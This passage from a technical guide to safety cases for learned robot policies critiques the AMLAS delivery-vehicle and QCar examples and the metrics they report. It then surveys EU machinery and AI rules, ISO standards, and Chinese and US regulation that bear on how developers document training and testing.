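The second requirement sets a limit for each mission, but the team reported only averages. If the vehicle spent 5 timesteps in unsafe zones in each of 800 missions and 60 in each of the other 200, the average would be 16, close to the reported 15.94, yet a fifth of the missions would have reached three times the limit. The model checking has the same weakness, because it also calculates an average.

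A crash can make the average time spent in an unsafe zone look better because it ends the mission early. A vehicle that hits the obstacle after three timesteps can have spent at most three in an unsafe zone.

The records may leave out even more unsafe time when a vehicle runs out of energy. In the internal tests, 60.2% of missions reached the goal and 7.56% ended in a collision, so about 32% must have run out of energy. The trial ends when that happens. If the vehicle has stopped in an unsafe zone, its goods will stay there until someone collects them, but none of that time is counted. Successful missions used an average of 89 of the 250 units of energy, which suggests that many of the vehicles that ran out were stuck, not just slow.

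The developers could fix much of this by reporting the share of missions that exceed 20 timesteps and the vehicle's location at the end of each mission, both of which the simulator can supply.

#### Performance presented as safety

Reaching the goal is mainly a performance target. A vehicle that stayed parked in a safe place would fail the first requirement without endangering the goods or anyone nearby. A minimum success rate is still useful, as it was in the kitchen arm's release test, but listing it as a safety requirement makes it unclear which hazard it controls. The hazard here seems to be a vehicle stranded in an unsafe zone, and the success rate doesn't measure that.

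The requirements would be easier to test if the developers separated the two. In this version, the figures of 1 in 100 are invented:

| Original requirement | Clearer version |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.6. | Performance: reach the goal in at least 60% of missions. Safety: run out of energy inside an unsafe zone in at most 1 mission in 100. |
| Spend no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone. | Spend more than 20 timesteps in total in unsafe zones in at most 1 mission in 100. |
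| Collide with a probability of at most 0.1. | Collide in at most 1 mission in 10, tested separately for starts near the obstacle, with a written reason for choosing 1 in 10. |

The last row needs a reason because the paper doesn't explain where 0.1 came from. One collision in ten deliveries is a lot if each collision causes serious damage and people have to retrieve the vehicle.

#### Errors in the printed formulas

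The formulas for model checking appear to swap two situations. The paper defines situation 2 as a collision and situation 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas as written require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%.

The printed reward has a similar problem. It subtracts penalties that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 points. The collision figure from the internal tests is also odd, since 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions.

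These are probably mistakes in the write-up, because the model checker's results agree with the direct tests, and a vehicle that earned points for crashing would probably have crashed more often. But a reviewer can't be sure from the paper alone, so a safety case should include the files that actually ran, such as the reward code and the model checker's input, as well as a description of them. Imrie and colleagues say that full details of their models are in an online repository, where a reviewer should start checking.

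The agreement between model checking and direct testing is also limited as evidence, because the simplified description came from missions run by the same policy in the same simulator and would repeat any error in the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues ask for separate evidence that a simplified model represents the real system.

### York's robot arm

The delivery vehicle existed only in simulation, and the example assumes that the simulator represents the vehicle's environment perfectly. A developer of a physical robot has to show how closely the simulator matches the real environment. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a real wheeled robot, and four of the five researchers have already worked on a robot arm.

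*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a project to train an industrial arm to handle objects inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for radioactive material. The team built a physical test version with a two-finger gripper, two cameras, 3D-printed fuel pellets and a makeshift glass wall that could confuse the cameras. It also built a simulated copy for training.

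The project started with two hazard analyses, one of the arm's functions and one of its software. The resulting requirements cover identifying objects and putting them in the right place, handling them safely, finishing the task and keeping the glovebox intact. The team also wrote down its assumptions, including that objects are not tangled together and that nobody will step in to correct the arm. A reviewer can check each assumption against a real glovebox, and if the objects there are often tangled, the safety case doesn't apply.

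Because it used a simulator, the team also had to prove that the simulator's physics is accurate enough and that the simulated glovebox is similar enough to the real one. Imrie also told an audience of nuclear specialists that tests designed to make the system fail are invaluable, because they help show that the team understands how it behaves. Imrie and Stefanakos give no failure rates for the arm, and in June 2025 a more complete application of AMLAS was still to come. The project therefore shows how a team can start a safety case for a learned arm, but does not yet provide an example of a finished safety case.

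### Records made during development and cases assembled afterwards

Some developers don't think about a safety case until the robot works. Sivakumar's thesis at York University in Toronto shows what they can still do at that point. Sivakumar built a safety case for the QCar, a small model car made by Quanser, after other researchers had trained it to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars were also crossing.

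Because the policy was already finished, Sivakumar used only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, leaving out the stages for data, training and verification. This produced 10 records and 3 arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by contrast, applied all of AMLAS to a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. That team built its safety case during development and produced all 34 items. According to Sivakumar, the SMIRK project took about two years.

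The missing stages matter because the case relies on results the car's developers had already published. It uses those from four traffic scenarios twice, first as evidence that the requirements are right and then as evidence that the car meets them. The same results can't independently support both claims. If the four scenarios left out a common danger, the requirements could miss it and the car would still pass.

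One requirement is that the car avoid a collision at least 96% of the time. The thesis gives no hazard-based reason for 96%, which allows four collisions in every hundred crossings. The limit was written after the results, so someone may have chosen it because the car already met it. The hazard analysis lists unintended acceleration as a separate danger, but no later requirement addresses it directly.

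A developer can repair some of these gaps later and not others:

| Question | With records from development | With a case assembled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Did the limit come before the result? | The dated requirement shows it. | Only an older document can show it. |
| Did the test scenes stay hidden from the developers? | The verification log shows who had access. | Usually unknown for old tests. New scenes solve this for future tests. |
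| How many versions did the team test? | The development log lists them. | Unknown, unless someone kept the results. |
| Does the robot meet the limit now? | The latest tests show it. | New tests can show it just as well. |

The last row is the best argument for assembling a safety case late. A developer with an old robot and poor records can still write requirements based on the robot's hazards, ask an independent team to test it and publish the results. That is much better than having no safety case, and Sivakumar's work also gives other researchers a public example to study. But no new test can recover how the policy came to behave as it does. When the policy fails, the developers will have fewer clues about whether the data, the reward or the choice of model caused the failure.

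### When the paperwork is complete and the robot is unsafe

A developer can complete every record that AMLAS requires and still release a dangerous robot, because the hazard analysis may have missed something or the tests may have measured the wrong thing. After internal testing, the delivery vehicle's developers had a full set of plans and results and believed that it met every requirement, but the 250 missions near the obstacle showed that it did not.

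Tools can make complete records easier to produce. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype that tracks a team's progress and builds the safety case automatically as the team adds records. However, a team can complete every step in the tool and still have incorrect records.

A safety argument can be convincing even if no real test was done. Sivakumar also asked GPT-4 to write safety cases for three systems and compared them with published ones. One system recognises road conditions from the sound of a car's tyres. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, GPT-4's drafts for this system scored 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the published case without background information, and 0.88 with it. The measure is crude, but the result suggests that the text of a safety case can look right even if its author knows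 little about the system.

Bias is also a risk, because a team that sets out to support the claim "the robot is safe" may look for evidence that agrees. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* and propose SAFE-RL, a framework that replaces claims with 17 questions, such as whether the system can detect a situation outside its training. Developers have to give evidence for each answer.

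Three specialists tried Dearstyne and colleagues' method on their own work with drones and small ground vehicles. When asked about unfamiliar situations, one described a specific statistical check. Another admitted they had no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some way of detecting anomalies. A claim in a safety case might have hidden that gap, so asking a question helped. But that answer still has a tick beside it in the published table, so answering questions can also become a formality. Dearstyne and colleagues didn't test whether their method finds more problems than an ordinary safety case.

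Complete records don't prove that a robot is safe, but detailed records let other people find where the argument for its safety fails. Imrie and colleagues published their requirements, formulas, test plans and results, so readers can find the misleading average and the swapped situations. Nobody outside the team could have found either problem if they had published only a success rate of 60.2%.

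This reply depends on someone independent reading the records and having the power to delay a release. It also doesn't show that keeping records prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues describe uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but they present these as evidence that teams can apply the method. They cite no comparison of accident rates with and without it, and they list how to choose precise safety measures as an open question.

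A reviewer can learn more by following one problem through the records than by checking that every document exists. In the invented release test for the kitchen arm, Candidate A made three dangerous approaches in 300 runs. The reviewer could ask for the recording of one of them, the cause the team found, the change it made and the test of the next version. The dates should show that the team set the 1% limit before the test, and an engineer from outside the team should be able to repeat the run with the same version of the policy. If the team can produce only the final test report, the reviewer can see how the arm performed that day but can't tell whether anyone fixed what went wrong.

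## What standards and law ask developers to document

A developer may have to show its records to people outside the company, depending on the law where it sells the robot and the standards it chooses to follow. Most rules that apply on 6 December 2026 concern the finished machine. The European Union has scheduled rules that would cover training data, but robot developers don't have to meet them yet.

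| Instrument | Position on 6 December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | In force until 19 January 2027 | The finished machine |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Adopted, applies from 20 January 2027 | Mostly the finished machine and its safety software, with a little on data and development |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Data, training, testing and operation |
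| ISO 10218:2025 for industrial robots | Published, voluntary | The finished robot and its installation |
| ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance actively | In preparation, no publication date announced by September | Safety requirements for the robot |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 on AI and functional safety | In preparation | AI used in safety functions |
| China's plan for humanoid standards | Draft, public comment closed on 23 September | Testing, grading, identification and safety governance |
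| United States | No federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation | Workplaces and finished products |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine in the EU, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, write a technical file and attach the CE mark. Some requirements closely fit the kitchen arm, such as the rule that nothing the machine is holding may fall, which would include a knife.

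The kitchen arm might be exempt from the regulation. Household appliances for domestic use are exempt if they come under EU law on electrical or radio equipment, but the regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A table-clearing robot for families could plausibly count as one, but the same arm sold to cafés would not. Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are also exempt. A team can therefore develop a laboratory prototype without a technical file, and then have few early records to put in the file for the product.

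#### Safety functions and self-evolving behaviour

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Slowing down near a person is a safety function of the kitchen arm, but stacking plates is not.

The regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The same rule applies when the manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

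The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after the sale, so a fixed model would not qualify even if the developer replaced it every month. One passage supports this reading, as it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour.

Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* gives a wider reading based on how adaptable a system is, so a model trained before sale could count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek (2025) notes that most machine-learning models stay fixed in use, so the choice between these readings affects most products. Intertek, a certification company, could gain work from the wider reading. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but developers can't yet be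 sure that authorities will accept it.

Official guidance on AI safety functions is still missing. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the European Commission has released four chapters of its own guide. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the material about these functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

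For a café version of the kitchen arm, the two readings would work out like this:

| Design | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner and a conventional controller slow the arm near people. | The developer |
| A trained person detector slows the arm, and the detector stays fixed after sale. | The developer on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, a notified body if the detector adapts during operation. |
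| A trained person detector slows the arm and keeps learning in use. | A notified body assesses the detector. |
| The developer relies on a fixed policy to keep the arm away from people. | The developer on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, a notified body if the policy adapts during operation. |

The first row applies when the developer buys the scanner. Devices that detect people are on a separate list, and their manufacturers need a notified body unless they follow official standards that cover every relevant requirement.

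#### What goes into the technical file

The manufacturer has to keep the technical file for at least ten years and show it to national authorities when they have good reason to ask. The file and the related logs cover some stages of development much better than others:

| Stage | What the manufacturer has to keep | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The risk assessment, the protective measures and the risks that remain | None. It covers the whole machine. |
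| Data and training | A description of the data and development processes, "where appropriate" | Only if sensor data control safety-related operations |
| Validation | Results of the tests and calculations that show the machine meets the requirements | No duty to list the versions that failed |
| Operation | Data on safety-related decisions, for one year | Only for machines with self-evolving behaviour, and only for their safety software |
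| Updates | A log of interventions and of safety software versions, for five years | No equivalent log for other software versions |

The second row is the regulation's only requirement directly about training. It would probably apply to the kitchen arm, because the arm's cameras help determine when it slows down. But the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A developer could describe the data in a few paragraphs without giving the cost limit, the share of recordings with people in them or the number of versions it tried.

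Authorities can also ask for the source code of safety-related software when they need it to check the machine. The regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that people can understand. A policy's learned parameters don't fit that definition, and the program that trained the policy isn't installed on the robot. Requesting source code would therefore give authorities the rules of a conventional speed limiter but very little information about a learned policy.

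A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". Compliance is easy to check for an arm that only packs boxes. A robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no obvious limit to its task, so its developer would have to specify one in writing, similar to an operating domain description.

### The AI Act's timetable for machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general rules for AI systems, with the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Machine builders might have had to meet these duties on top of those in machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It directs the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, where they must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the move as a late amendment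 that was long contentious.

The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, and must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Act's data rules address where training data came from, how people labelled it and whether it represents the people and places the system will meet. They would give an authority grounds to ask why a kitchen robot's training recordings include so few children. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, cautions that the effect will depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

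Manufacturers will work under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, but the new requirements may not apply until more than 18 months later. Manufacturers will also have little technical detail to follow during that time. In April 2026 the European Commission was reviewing about 670 older machinery standards for use under the regulation, and members of its expert group were concerned that these only partly covered AI. Once the Commission has officially cited a harmonised European standard, manufacturers that follow it can presume that their products meet the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Where no such standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science.

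The new requirements may not apply to the policy that moves the arm. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. The European Union has since clarified that AI meant only for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. The definition of a safety component still includes a part whose failure endangers people, which could describe a policy that controls a strong arm. Even so, the data rules would not apply to the policy if the developer can assess the arm without a notified body.

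### Robot standards from ISO and IEC

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes voluntary standards, which become binding only if a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on its installation, including the cell around it. Both parts concern the finished equipment, so a developer can follow the standard without explaining how it trained the robot's policy.

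Walking robots need different rules because cutting the power can make them fall. Agility Robotics is helping to write ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, and a related American technical report. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published by September 2026. ISO 25785-1 had no announced date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, had reached final approval and could appear at any time, which would change this count. In early October, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids without fences were still far from ready, although he expected such robots within 18 months.

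A robot's use determines which standard fits, as Le Fil Robotique points out. The same humanoid may need different standards on a production line and in a service job. ISO 25785-1 is for industry, so it won't directly cover a walking robot in a family home. The kitchen arm has a wheeled base and works in homes, so ISO 13482 is the closest match.

In another dispute, France said at the April meeting that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Commission, the draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while the regulation appears to require barriers. Developers of robots that share a room with people need to know which will prevail.

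Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a controller that stops an arm when a gate opens. In 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It offers guidance rather than requirements and distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside it that can still affect safety. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go further. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to it, wants developers to identify their AI models' limitations and why the models fail. That would apply to testing and operation, but it may or may not apply to training data, depending on the final text.

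### China and the United States

China's industry ministry has proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. The draft was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (闫, 2026). The draft covers ways to test and grade what robots can do, rules for giving each robot a unique identifier, and standards for safety, ethics and social impact. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards.

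Most of these topics concern the finished robot, and the reported ones don't include training data. Unique identifiers could help investigators connect an accident to a particular machine after release, but they would also need to know which policy version it was running. The draft is a plan for writing standards, so the number 100 doesn't indicate how strict they will be. The draft also defines humanoids by their human-like form, which probably excludes the kitchen arm.

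The United States has no single law that requires a technical file for every robot. Federal workplace law, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, requires employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. For robots in homes, consumer-product law requires companies to report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Both laws deal with robots in use and do not routinely require an account of how a robot's policy was trained. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary.

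This may change, since members of both parties in Congress are working on rules similar to Europe's, according to Agility Robotics. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation, Le Fil Robotique reports. Agility has relevant experience, but it also helps write those standards and would have less control over a law.

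### Why developers keep the policy outside the safety function

These rules give developers a strong reason to define the parts that protect people as a separate system that excludes the learned policy. That system might include a force limit, a person detector and an emergency stop. Separate safety layers are an older practice, but the separation can now also determine whether a third party has to assess the AI.

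The most immediate benefit is less work before release. Intertek (2025) warns that outside assessment of AI that influences safety functions adds complexity, time and cost, and that it is hard to prove anything about behaviour that can change.

Updates are the other big reason to keep the policy outside the boundary. If a notified body has certified a design, the European Union requires the manufacturer to report any change that may affect the design's conformity and to get additional approval. A certificate lasts at most five years, so a developer who updates a certified policy every month could need up to 60 approvals before it expires. If the policy is outside the boundary, the developer can retrain it without reopening the certificate. The regulation's rules on "substantial modification" wouldn't usually apply either, because they cover only changes that the manufacturer did not plan.

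The drawback is that the developer can no longer rely on the policy's good behaviour to meet the safety requirement. The plan for keeping the kitchen arm within 1 hard contact in 10,000 tasks relied on a policy that makes a dangerous approach in at most 1 task in 100. Without relying on the policy, the developer has to assume that it could make a dangerous approach in every task. Runtime protection may then miss only 1 approach in 10,000, and supporting that figure would take about 30,000 staged approaches without a miss, instead of 299. An engineering analysis of possible faults might show that a simple force limiter meets this target, but showing the same for a camera-based person detector would be much harder.

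A developer who keeps the policy's 1 in 100 figure in the risk assessment is relying on the policy to reduce a risk, and will find it difficult to argue that the policy has no safety function. A reviewer can check for this by looking for calculations in the file that use the policy's violation rate.

#### What the boundary leaves unexamined

Suppose the protection misses only 1 dangerous approach in 10,000, and the policy makes one such approach in every 100 tasks. The arm would then hit someone hard about once in a million tasks. If an update made the policy approach someone dangerously in every task, the rate would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000 tasks, without any change to the certified parts.

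Those parts also can't measure many hazards, such as peanuts served to an allergic guest. The manufacturer's own risk assessment still has to cover these hazards, because the essential requirements apply to the whole machine. But no independent assessor has to check that part of the assessment before the robot goes on sale.

The record-keeping requirements have the same gap. They cover decision data only from the safety software, so the manufacturer has no explicit duty to log what the policy commanded before that software intervened.

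Machine learning may also become part of safety functions as robots start working outside fences. Agility Robotics plans to run human detection on an NVIDIA computer inside its fifth-generation Digit. If a trained model does the detecting, it will be part of the robot's safety function, and whether a notified body has to assess it will depend on how the dispute over "self-evolving" is resolved.

Keeping the policy outside the certified function is reasonable for now, because assessors have few agreed standards for judging it. The developer can still ask an independent team to review the policy's data, training and tests, though no law requires it. A reviewer should check which system a certificate names. A certificate for the person detector is evidence that the robot can detect people, but it doesn't show how often the policy sends the arm towards them.
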